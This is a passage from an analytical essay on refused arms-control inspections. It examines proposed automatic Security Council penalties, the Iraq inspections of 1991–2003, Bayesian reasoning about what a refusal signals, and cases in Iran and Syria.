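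This is plausible but hard to test. Iran had already agreed with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003 to suspend enrichment voluntarily, and in return the three governments tacitly promised not to support a referral. A standing resolution might have removed the reason for that bargain. It might also have made some members more reluctant to find Iran noncompliant, because the finding would have had immediate effects.

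The Council did not take up the proposal. In September 2009 it adopted Resolution 1887, which stressed that noncompliance must come to its attention but set no binding response. Goldschmidt called the resolution significant but insufficient. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), he still asked for the standing resolution, but he had dropped the fixed arms embargo and left the Council to choose the level of sanctions. So when the IAEA Board referred Iran in September 2026, no set consequence followed.

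### Abusive requests and honest obstacles

A fixed penalty gives a rival more to gain from provoking a refusal, and it lets the rival harm even a compliant party that accepts every inspection. In the example, each inspection does that party 10 units of harm, so ten requests harm it as much as a proven violation would.

An agreement can limit abusive inspection requests by capping the number of requests and having a neutral body screen them. It could also make a state pay for abusive requests, but not for every request that finds nothing. Suppose one suspected site in five hides a violation and inspectors find 60 percent of violations. Requests made in good faith would then uncover a violation only 12 percent of the time. Charging states for the other 88 percent would stop most honest requests as well.

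Goldschmidt would leave the choice of cases to the agency's inspectors, who he says have the facts and the least political interest in the result. A rival state would then have no part in the formal decision, but it could still supply the intelligence behind it, which is what North Korea complained about in 1993.

Genuine obstacles to inspection are harder to deal with. Goldschmidt would allow a few days' grace and an exception for safety, which would cover an accident such as a chlorine leak, but a violator can use these exceptions too. If it has a one in four chance of passing off a false excuse, it loses only 60 on average from a penalty of 80, which is less than the 70 it expects to lose by admitting inspectors. The penalty would have to rise above 93 to make refusal the worse choice.

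If the rule accepts a wide range of excuses for refusing an inspection, the penalty must be harsher, and a harsher penalty does more harm when a true excuse is rejected. The solution is to accept only excuses that outsiders can check.

A reversible penalty also helps. A country wrongly made to stop enriching uranium for two months can start again, and others could compensate it for the lost time. Goldschmidt prefers to call such a suspension a precaution rather than a sanction. The distinction will not mean much to a compliant state whose plant stands idle, but the state is at least not accused of building a bomb.

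### Escalation and withdrawal

A sequence of penalties that nobody can stop may lead to war. Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, proposed something close to such a sequence for a state that resists correcting a material breach of its safeguards. Ford (2009) quotes his timetable in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”*. The Security Council would demand that the state reverse course in the first week, halt all international commerce with it in week three, end commercial flights in week five and impose a blockade in week seven. Military action would begin in week nine.

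The inequality does not justify a penalty that severe. R only has to exceed what a violator expects to lose from an inspection, and that loss depends on the ordinary penalty for cheating. If the penalty for cheating is a trade embargo, threatening a bombing campaign for refusal is excessive. It also leaves the Council with nothing worse to threaten if the state goes on to build a weapon.

The fixed penalties in Goldschmidt's draft stop at an arms embargo, after which the Council would decide what to do as usual. He says this would not affect the well-being of ordinary people. But an embargo could make a threatened government feel less secure, which is one of the main reasons governments want nuclear weapons. A safer design would let the Council vote to pause the penalties when talks are making progress. The 1994 deal with North Korea kept inspectors at Yongbyon for eight years, and a rigid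 timetable could have prevented that deal.

A state can also escape the penalty by leaving the agreement. A violator will admit inspectors, refuse them or withdraw, depending on which brings the smallest loss. If it loses only 30 by withdrawing, raising the penalty for refusal from 40 to 400 won't change its choice.

For this reason Goldschmidt proposed a second standing resolution. If a state withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after a finding of noncompliance, the Security Council would treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace. The IAEA would seal the nuclear material and equipment the state had received as a member and remove them from the country as soon as possible. When critics warned that pressure could drive Iran out of the treaty, he asked whether it would not be better for Iran to leave now than in five or ten years.

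His question has some force if the state will leave anyway, but an undecided state might stay and keep admitting some inspectors. The plan to remove material is also weak, because a government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to let them back in to remove its uranium. Goldschmidt made a similar point in 2018 about suppliers who expect a departing state to return what they sold it. He preferred safeguards agreements for individual plants, signed before any delivery, that stay in force after withdrawal. These would preserve the duty to admit inspectors but could not force the state to honour it.

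### Allies and great powers

The arms control analyst James Acton called the Security Council's "inability" to respond quickly and firmly the central problem of the non-proliferation regime, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009). A violator that expects an ally to protect it will discount any penalty. If there is an even chance that the ally will block a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is only 50, and the violator refuses the inspection. If the ally is just as likely to block the penalty for a proven violation, the violator may admit inspectors, but only because it has less to fear from what they find.

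Goldschmidt thinks the permanent members could agree on a general rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea* (2011) calls this a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from political philosophy for choosing rules without knowing one's own position under them. But the members would already have some idea of whom the rule might hurt, because Russia, China and the United States know which governments they protect, and everyone knows which countries enrich uranium.

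Ford, another former State Department official, attended IAEA Board meetings on Iran from 2003. He shares Goldschmidt's frustration with the veto but doubts that the permanent members would give it up. Normally, any of the five can block a measure in the Council. Under a truly automatic rule, the measure would take effect unless they agreed to stop it, so the IAEA Board would make the real decision. Ford saw the Board take more than three years to report Iran, and he fears that the extra power would make it even more political.

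Goldschmidt replies that no country has a veto on the Board, which can decide by a simple majority, and that his resolution leaves the Council's veto intact. Keeping the veto answers Ford's worry about the Council's authority, but it gives up most of the certainty that makes a fixed penalty attractive. The permanent members may support a proposal that keeps their veto, but it may then fail to deter a state allied with one of them.

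Ford also warns against letting a state end the penalty just by opening the disputed site. If Iran could clean a building, admit inspectors and escape all consequences, it would lose nothing by hiding the work. He compares this to letting a burglar go free if he pays for the goods found on him. Goldschmidt's draft partly avoids the problem because its restrictions last until the IAEA is satisfied about the whole country. Ford supported a modest version that gave inspectors more powers, though he did not expect the Council to adopt even that.

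The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran is an example of a penalty that a veto could not block. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, a party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to perform its side. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a single permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the continued suspension. The rule applied to any serious failure by Iran to meet its commitments, not specifically to refused inspections.

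Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. China and Russia proposed a six-month extension of sanctions relief, but four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained, as Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025) reported. According to a United Nations transcript, Britain told the Council that six earlier resolutions had come back into force on 28 September.

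Russia and China then denied that the snapback had taken effect. The United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* records Russia's claim that nobody had validly triggered it and China's claim that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the opposing view of the three European governments, that only the parts of the resolution that suspended sanctions had expired.

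The dispute has had practical effects. The committee that oversees the sanctions formally exists again, but in September 2026 it had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Britain insists that every UN member must enforce the sanctions, including an arms embargo. If Russia and China do not, Iran can still buy weapons from two of the world's largest arms producers, which makes the penalty much smaller in practice than in writing.

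A penalty is less vulnerable to this kind of resistance if one supplier can impose it alone. In 2007 Goldschmidt urged Russia not to deliver fuel for Iran's power plant at Bushehr unless Iran accepted safeguards there that would remain in force even if it left the treaty. Russia did not need a Security Council vote to do this, but it had to be willing to risk the sale, and a supplier allied with the buyer may be unwilling to do so.

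## Why a party with nothing to hide might refuse: theory and Iraq

A council can impose a fixed penalty for a refusal without deciding what the refusal means, but to treat it as evidence, the council needs to know how often compliant parties refuse, and why. One argument from economics implies that compliant parties should almost never refuse. Iraq is the best-known counterexample. It repeatedly blocked inspectors between 1991 and 1998, at first to hide weapons work and later, for the most part, with no banned weapons left to hide. American and British leaders still took its conduct as a sign of guilt when they invaded in March 2003.

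### Why silence can signal guilt

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers on sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. If a seller can prove its product's quality at no cost, and buyers believe the proof, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who stays silent. Nearly every seller will therefore disclose the quality of its product.

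The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose outsiders know that four states have 0, 10, 20 and 30 tonnes of a banned chemical, but not which state has which amount. Any of the states can prove its figure by admitting inspectors. If all four refuse, outsiders will assume that each has the average, 15 tonnes. The states with 0 and 10 tonnes then look worse than they are, so they open their sites. Outsiders now know that a state still refusing has 20 or 30 tonnes, and assume 25. The state with 20 therefore gains by opening too. That leaves only the state with 30 tonnes refusing, so outsiders can infer how much it has.

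President George W. Bush reasoned in much the same way. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of Iraqi decisions that uses captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, Bush later recalled wondering on the eve of war why Saddam, if he had no banned weapons, would accept a war he was almost certain to lose.

One condition of the argument is that a state loses nothing by showing the evidence. Suppose that a state loses 1 for each tonne outsiders suspect it of having, and that the state with no chemical would lose 20 by exposing an unrelated military secret. It would rather be suspected of having 15 tonnes than open its site. The state with 10 tonnes still opens, which leaves the states with none, 20 and 30, and an average of about 17. Because the honest state refuses, the state with 20 tonnes can refuse too and be suspected of having less than it does.

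The state must also trust the inspectors and whoever acts on their report. Opening a site brings no benefit if the state expects the inspectors to pass what they see to an enemy, or expects sanctions to continue whatever they find. And the state must have proof to show. A government that has destroyed its records may lack that proof even if it opens every building.

### When a state wants to look armed

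Grossman and Milgrom's sellers all want to make a good impression, but a government with enemies may prefer to look dangerous. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and a big power that has to decide whether to attack without knowing. The small power can preserve the doubt by refusing inspectors. If the doubt alone deters an attack, the small power has less reason to pay for real weapons, so ambiguity can reduce the spread of arms.

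An example with invented figures shows how this can make a refusal worthless as evidence. Suppose a hostile neighbour gains 20 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 80 by attacking an armed one. It will hold back if it thinks the chance of weapons is above 20 percent. Of 100 threatened states, 30 have secretly armed, and they refuse inspectors because a treaty bans the weapons. If the other 70 admitted inspectors, the neighbour would learn that they were unarmed and could attack them. If they refuse too, the neighbour sees a 30 percent chance of weapons behind every refusal and would lose an average of 10 by attacking. So all 100 refuse, and a refusal doesn't help anyone tell which states are armed.

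The bluff works only if enough states have actually armed. If only ten of the 100 had, the neighbour would gain 10 on average by attacking, so refusing inspectors would protect nobody.

A bluff is also risky because a refusal that deters a neighbour may persuade a more powerful state that it has to attack before the weapons are ready. Many wars have been traced to this kind of uncertainty. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), a survey of the research, lists doubts about an opponent's capabilities, past actions and future intentions among the causes of conflict. One explanation of Iraq's conduct is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was armed and the United States to think he wasn't.

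### How far a refusal should shift belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation after a refusal. Let q be the probability before it, a the share of violators that refuse, and b the share of compliant parties that refuse. Then

P(violation, given refusal) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose 20 of 100 parties are violators and 80 percent of violators refuse inspection, which makes 16 refusals. If 10 percent of the 80 compliant parties also refuse, they add eight. Violators then account for 16 of the 24 refusals, so a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 20 percent to 67 percent. If 40 percent of compliant parties refuse instead, they add 32. Violators then account for 16 of 48 refusals, and the probability rises only to 33 percent.

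The diagnostic value of a refusal is the ratio a/b, which is 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. The result also depends heavily on what the council believed beforehand:

| Compliant parties that refuse | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

In the bottom row, compliant parties refuse as often as violators do, and a refusal changes nothing.

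If a refusal makes a council more suspicious, consent must make it at least a little less suspicious. When 10 percent of compliant parties refuse, 76 of the 100 parties admit inspectors, and only four of those 76 are violators. Consent therefore lowers the probability of a violation from 20 percent to about 5 percent before the inspectors have looked at anything.

A council can also err by treating each refusal as separate evidence of a violation. If three refusals each have a diagnostic value of 2 and each has its own cause, their combined value is 8. But a state may refuse all three times for the same reason, such as a fear that the inspectors are spies. The second and third refusals then add very little, and a long record of obstruction can look like much stronger evidence than it is.

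### Refusals in 1991 that hid weapons work

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and all missiles with a range above 150 km, and tied the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

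Saddam at first wanted to continue his weapons programs. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's research on uranium centrifuges, recalled an order to resume the program immediately after the war. Saddam soon changed his mind and had most of the banned weapons and many of the records destroyed in secret. He let his officials declare only what they thought the inspectors already knew. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programs, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to limit it in this way.

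Duelfer (2010), who later became UNSCOM's deputy head, recalls that within weeks of the first inspections, Iraq was denying access to places known to hold weapons materials. In June, Iraqi guards fired into the air as inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military site with equipment for enriching uranium. The Security Council held emergency meetings but could agree only to send senior officials to Baghdad, a response Duelfer considered weak.

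In August the Council adopted Resolution 707, which condemned Iraq's conduct as a "material breach" of Resolution 687 and demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access. Ifft explains that in treaty law a material breach is the repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The ceasefire rested on Resolution 687, so a material breach could be used to justify renewed war.

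The obstruction continued. In September, inspectors found documents describing Iraq's work on a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a parking lot for four days to stop them from leaving with the papers.

These refusals were strong evidence because inspectors had seen the trucks and had the documents. Iraq also had few other reasons for keeping inspectors away from those sites, since the inspections had just begun and Saddam's advisers still expected them to end quickly.

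Even in these years, a refusal did not always mean that Iraq still had the weapons. It could also be hiding a violation that was largely over. To conceal Iraq's centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, Obeidi's team stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable enriched uranium. Obeidi first assumed that Saddam wanted to restart the program later, but by 1993 he had concluded that the inspectors had effectively dismantled it and that the deceptions had become more of a reaction to foreign pressure.

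### The confession that made matters worse

Kamil fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995 and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraq's leaders did not know how much he would reveal, so they decided to disclose material before he did. Officials packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. Iraq could then blame him for hiding it all.

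After the 2003 invasion, the CIA concluded that Iraq had handed over the boxes in a genuine attempt to tell the truth while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. But the boxes and the admissions that followed showed that Iraq had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads and had lied about it for four years. The weapons surprised the UN, and the inspectors grew more suspicious and made their inspections more intrusive.

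Grossman and Milgrom argue that a party that is better than its reputation gains by showing its evidence. But each new piece of evidence Iraq showed also proved that it had lied earlier. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post that quotes Gudrun Harrer's book on the nuclear inspections, gives the example of a filament-winding machine. The inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, and admitting to it would only have made them ask what else Iraq had left out. Jafar Jafar, a leading scientist in the nuclear program, said that one cover-up had led to another until the policy backfired on the officials.

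In November 1995 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that the UN had proof of 200 biological bombs and that Iraq now had to prove it had destroyed them. But in 1991 Iraq had got rid of most of the records that could have confirmed the destruction.

### Obstruction from 1996 to 1998

UNSCOM now began to investigate how Iraq had hidden things, which took inspectors to military headquarters, palaces and the security services. This was reasonable, because the organization that protected Saddam had also helped to hide weapons documents. It also meant the inspectors were asking to see how Saddam stayed alive and in power.

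In June 1996 Iraq kept inspectors out of several such sites. The Security Council called this a clear violation in Resolution 1060 and demanded access. Ten days later UNSCOM and Iraq agreed on special procedures for sensitive sites, an early form of managed access in which a small team would go in first. Iraq continued to obstruct the inspectors, and in June 1997 the Council adopted Resolution 1115, which suspended its regular reviews of the sanctions and threatened further measures. That autumn Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave. The Council responded in November with Resolution 1137, which banned foreign travel by officials who had obstructed inspections. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day but let them back about a week later, after Russia intervened.

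The dispute then moved to eight presidential compounds. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated an agreement that opened them to inspectors accompanied by diplomats. The Council endorsed it in Resolution 1154 and warned of the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke it. Inspectors toured the compounds that spring and found no banned weapons, though Iraq had had plenty of time to clear the buildings.

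On 5 August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating. The Council condemned the decision in Resolution 1194 and suspended the sanctions reviews again. When Iraq also stopped the remaining monitoring at the end of October, the Council called this a "flagrant violation" in Resolution 1205. Iraq backed down on 14 November, under threat of attack, but UNSCOM soon reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Saddam did not let inspectors back for almost four years.

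Saddam seems to have had little to hide by then. In a recorded meeting shortly before the break, he worried that even his comrades might think Iraq still had chemical weapons and missiles. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told them. Searches after 2003 largely confirmed his claim. The meeting was also private, though he could still have lied to his advisers.

Saddam had also stopped expecting anything in return for access. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Since sanctions would continue either way, the only extra penalty for refusing was the bombing, which he expected and chose to accept. Obeidi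 thought the strikes had made Iraq less willing to cooperate.

### Incomplete cooperation in 2002 and 2003

In November 2002, the Security Council unanimously decided in Resolution 1441 that Iraq was already in material breach and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. False statements or omissions in Iraq's new weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a "further material breach".

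This came close to making refusal count as noncompliance, and in one respect it went further, because Iraq could breach the resolution by cooperating less than fully, even if it turned nobody away. But the Council did not attach an automatic penalty. The inspectors would report any failure, and the Council, which had warned of "serious consequences", would then meet to consider it. The United States and Britain held that they needed no further Council decision before using force, but France, Russia and China disagreed.

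Iraq then opened its sites, including the palaces, with little delay. Blix, who now led the UN inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq was cooperating rather well on access but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Iraq's declaration of about 12,000 pages left old questions unanswered, and scientists were reluctant to talk in private. Cooperation later improved, and Blix recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people to interview. Inspectors found a violation, a type of missile that could fly about 30 km beyond the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy the missiles.

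The American government treated the gaps in Iraq's cooperation as evidence of hidden stocks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all estimates of those stocks started from the weapons and materials that inspectors could not account for when they left in 1998. The evidence on Iraq's nuclear program was better. The IAEA had reported in 1999 that it saw no sign that Iraq still had any practical capability to make material for a weapon.

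Iraq's past also dominated the CIA's thinking. Time summed up the agency's own 2006 review as an admission that the CIA believed Saddam was lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that obtained the document, the review blamed analysts for failing to look at the deception "through an Iraqi prism".

By Bayes' rule, if Iraq's refusals from 1996 to 1998 were evidence of weapons, its decision to open the sites in 2002 was evidence against them. Charles Duelfer, who led the later search for the weapons, came to share this view. He told senators that Iraq's admission of inspectors had been a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). It was therefore a further mistake to treat both the refusals and the later access as signs of guilt, and officials who did so left Iraq no way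 to lower their suspicion by its conduct.

### What the search found

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". *On-Site Inspections* points out that the group had more people, time and access than the UN inspectors and reached much the same result.

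Iraq was still not fully compliant. The key findings published with the group's study *Regime Strategic Intent* confirm that Iraq hid some missile equipment until late 1991 so that it could rebuild its force later. The group found no evidence that Iraq kept long-range Scud-type missiles after that, but it found plans for new missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which reached production. American troops also recovered thousands of old chemical munitions in the following years, nearly all left over from the 1980s.

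The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild Iraq's WMD capability once sanctions had ended, although it found no written plan. An inspector in 1997 could therefore have judged Saddam's intentions correctly but been wrong about what a closed site contained. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, notes that Duelfer's report for the group left open a small possibility that some weapons remained.

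### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

Historians have offered several explanations, and the evidence for them varies in quality. Recordings of Saddam's meetings are the best source, because his officials spoke privately and did not yet know how events would turn out, although they were also afraid of him. Interviews with captured officials are weaker evidence. The Survey Group warned that many of its detainees feared prosecution and blamed people who were dead or had fled, though it checked some of their statements against documents.

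Concern for the safety of the regime explains much of the obstruction after 1995. The requests that caused the most trouble concerned palaces, guards and security services. Saddam's government took the new investigation as proof that the weapons issue was a pretext for removing him. An unnamed officer cited in a Taipei Times opinion article (2004) makes the stronger claim that after 1995 Iraq blocked inspectors only when it saw a direct threat to its president. A single anonymous source is weak evidence that Iraq had no other reason, but the claim is consistent with the sites in dispute.

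A closely related reason is fear of espionage, and Iraq's fear was partly justified. American intelligence used UNSCOM, as officials told reporters in January 1999. The CIA had also supported an attempted coup in 1996, so an inspector's notes on where the guards slept could have been useful to plotters. When Blix took over the new inspection body, he promised to throw out any staff member working for another agency, according to *On-Site Inspections*. The same paper suggests that some of Iraq's most outrageous behaviour may have come from fear that inspectors searching its files would find sensitive material unrelated to weapons.

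The best-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. According to RFE/RL, the Survey Group found that he had followed a strategy of deliberate ambiguity, mainly to deter Iran, and that until late 2002 many senior officers were unsure what Iraq had. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react.

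This account rests mostly on interviews given after the war, when Saddam had been defeated and had good reason to describe his conduct as strategy. It also tends to mix the claim that he wanted weapons because of Iran with the claim that he turned inspectors away in order to look armed. Detainees gave the group plenty of testimony for the first claim, and the Arms Control Association reported that Duelfer told the Senate much the same, but that doesn't establish the second. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new support for the bluff in the recordings. In them, Saddam and his advisers talk at length about how to persuade the UN that the weapons were gone, which is inconsistent with wanting people to think Iraq still had them. He may have wanted some doubt to remain in Tehran, but the evidence that this led him to refuse inspections is weak.

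The remaining explanation is that officials were covering up past cheating. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped because both new revelations and continued denial made it less likely that sanctions would end. By 2002, admitting past deception would also strengthen the case for war. The government also struggled to control its own officials. Those who had spent years hiding documents could not be sure that an order to cooperate was meant seriously, or that Saddam wouldn't punish them for what they disclosed. Braut-Hegghammer bases this account on new primary sources that record arguments inside the Iraqi government over what to disclose and deny.

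*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts this account but argues that it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. It argues that Iraq stopped cooperating because the United States never credibly promised that cooperation would end the sanctions. The recordings support this well for 1993 to 1998. The theory has trouble explaining 2002, as the study acknowledges, because Saddam readmitted inspectors when he had less reason than ever to expect relief.

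Several of these explanations probably applied at once. A guard who stopped inspectors at a palace gate in 1997 may have been protecting his president from a coup, while an official in the same building was worried about a file from 1991.

### What an Iraqi refusal was worth

Iraq's refusals lost most of their value as evidence of violation between 1991 and 1998, mainly because a compliant Iraq became more likely to refuse too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a violator would have refused 80 percent of the time throughout. In 1991 the inspectors wanted to see trucks and weapons sites, and a compliant Iraq might have refused 10 percent of the time. A violator would then have been 8 times as likely to refuse. By 1997 the inspectors wanted to enter the headquarters of Saddam's bodyguards, while the United States was calling for his removal. If a compliant Iraq would have refused 70 percent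 of such requests, a violator was only about 1.1 times as likely to refuse, and a refusal would have raised a 20 percent suspicion to 22 percent.

Few people in 1997 started from a 20 percent chance that Iraq had hidden weapons. After the revelations of 1995, an analyst could reasonably have put the chance at 60 percent, and a refusal with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 would have raised it to about 62 percent. Almost all of the suspicion would have come from Iraq's history of lying rather than the latest refusal. Analysts who treated each refusal as new confirmation were in effect counting that history repeatedly.

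Iraq's past lies were still relevant evidence, but they could not show whether the government, which had later destroyed its weapons, had built new ones. Only better access or better records could have settled that.

Managed access makes refusal stronger evidence of violation, because it leaves a compliant party with fewer reasons to refuse. The procedures for sensitive sites that UNSCOM agreed to in 1996 were a step toward managed access, so Iraq's later obstruction was somewhat more suspicious. But the procedures could do little to ease Saddam's fear that some inspectors were working for a government that wanted him out of power, because that fear was justified.

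## What other refused inspections turned out to hide

Iraq's record shows that a government can obstruct inspectors even when it has little left to hide, but we can't tell from one country how common this is. The table lists six other disputes. In three there was a hidden violation, in two no one could find anything hidden, and one was never settled.

| Case | What was asked | What was refused or delayed | Reason given | What was later found | How sure |
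|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye workshop, Iran, 2003 | A visit and samples | Full entry for about three months, samples for six | No duty without an Additional Protocol | Secret centrifuge tests with uranium | Very sure, since Iran admitted them |
| Varamin and Marivan, Iran, 2020 | Entry to two undeclared sites | Entry for seven to eight months | No duty to answer claims about the past | Uranium particles, linked to a programme that ended in the early 2000s | Fairly sure, but Iran denies it |
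| Dair Alzour, Syria, from 2008 | Records, debris and entry to three related sites | The three sites until 2024; records and debris throughout Assad's rule | Sites were military, debris was gone | An undeclared reactor and its fuel | Very sure about the reactor, less so about its purpose |
| *Yinhe*, Chinese ship, 1993 | A search for chemical-weapon ingredients | American boarding at sea; a port search came about a month later | No right to search, and no such cargo | Nothing | Very sure |
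| Kumchang-ri tunnels, North Korea, 1998–1999 | An American visit | Entry for about nine months | A security site with no nuclear role | Empty tunnels | Sure there was no reactor, unsure of the purpose |
| New START, Russia, 2022–2023 | Inspections of nuclear bases | All inspections | Travel limits favoured the Americans; later, the war in Ukraine | No proven excess of warheads | Unsettled |

### The Kalaye workshop

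In February 2003, the IAEA asked to see the Kalaye workshop because of public reports that Iran might have enriched uranium there. Iran said it had made centrifuge parts at the workshop but had never used nuclear material there. The agency also wanted to swab the surfaces, because work with uranium usually leaves particles behind.

Iran had a respectable legal reason to decline. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) accepted that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made centrifuge parts. The agency based its request on Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran replied that it had to allow such visits and sampling only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not yet signed. The first refusal therefore probably did not breach Iran's access obligations, even though it hid something.

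Iran let inspectors in well before it let them take samples. In June it turned away inspectors who had come to collect them, CBS News reported, and the IAEA's August 2003 report records another refusal in July. When inspectors took samples in August, they found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared.

On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, the tests had used 1.9 kg of gas that Iran had earlier said might have leaked through faulty valves. The admission makes Kalaye one of the strongest cases on record, because nobody has to infer the violation from the refusal or even the particles.

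Iran blamed the particles on imported centrifuge parts and said it had never enriched uranium above 1.2 percent. In 2005 the agency concluded that its results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. Anyone who had taken the refusal and the particles as proof that Iran was making highly enriched uranium at Kalaye would probably have been wrong, although Iran was hiding something.

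### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran had a clearer duty to admit inspectors in 2020, because it was then applying the Additional Protocol. In January of that year the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites, near Varamin and Marivan. Iran answered that it did not have to respond to allegations about its past, and said these rested on fabricated Israeli intelligence. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate. Iran opened one site in late August, after Grossi visited Tehran, and the other in September.

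According to IAEA (2025), inspectors found man-made uranium particles at both sites, as they had at a third, Turquzabad, in 2019. They did not ask to enter a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, in those years, because Iran had levelled and cleaned it so thoroughly that the agency saw no value in a visit.

The agency then spent almost five years asking where the uranium had come from. According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), it concluded in May 2025 that three locations had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) identifies the three as Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. Turquzabad was instead a store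 for nuclear material or equipment left over from the programme.

The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The sites had been open for years by then, so the Board was not punishing Iran for the delay of 2020. Letting inspectors in late had only shifted the dispute from access to the particles found at the sites.

In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran said its security authorities had found clues that sabotage or a malicious act had contaminated the sites. A saboteur could have planted uranium particles, but would have had to reach three separate places, and sabotage does not explain why Iran demolished Lavisan-Shian. Iran had a stronger case at Marivan, where the agency accepted in 2023 that a mine once run by a Soviet organization was a possible source of the particles, though it did not withdraw its wider assessment of the site.

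The evidence for a secret programme is strong, but weaker than the admission at Kalaye. It also concerns work that had ended more than 15 years before Iran refused the visits. Iran may have been protecting an old lie in 2020, much as Iraq was in the late 1990s. The agency's conclusion does not show that Iran was doing any weapons work at Varamin or Marivan when it kept the inspectors out.

### Syria after Dair Alzour

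In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that Israel later described as a secret reactor near completion. Syria levelled the site. On 23 June 2008 it admitted IAEA inspectors and gave them unrestricted access to all the buildings there (IAEA 2008), but it provided no documents to support its claim that the destroyed building was an ordinary military one. Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, writes that Syria refused an inspection of the bombed site in 2008 but does not mention the June visit.

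There was no second visit. Syria also kept the agency out of three other sites that seemed to be connected with the building, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It argued that all four places were military and non-nuclear, so it had no further obligations, and that it had disposed of the debris and could not show it to the agency (IAEA, 2010). The first argument became much weaker when the agency repeatedly offered managed access to all four places, which would have let Syria cover anything secret and unrelated (another IAEA report of 2010 records the offer). Syria chose to keep the sites shut.

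In June 2011 the Board found Syria in noncompliance. In its resolution (IAEA, 2011), it noted Syria's lack of cooperation "with serious concern" but, more importantly, concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. The North Korean finding in 1993 was almost the reverse, because the Board was sure that access had been refused but could not say what the refusal was hiding. In Syria it used satellite images and other outside information to reach a conclusion about the building, and the refusals only added to its concern.

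Assad's government relented in 2024, shortly before it fell that December, and inspectors took samples that contained uranium particles. Several news reports say the samples came from the bombed site. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) more precisely attributes them to the three related locations that Syria had kept closed since 2008.

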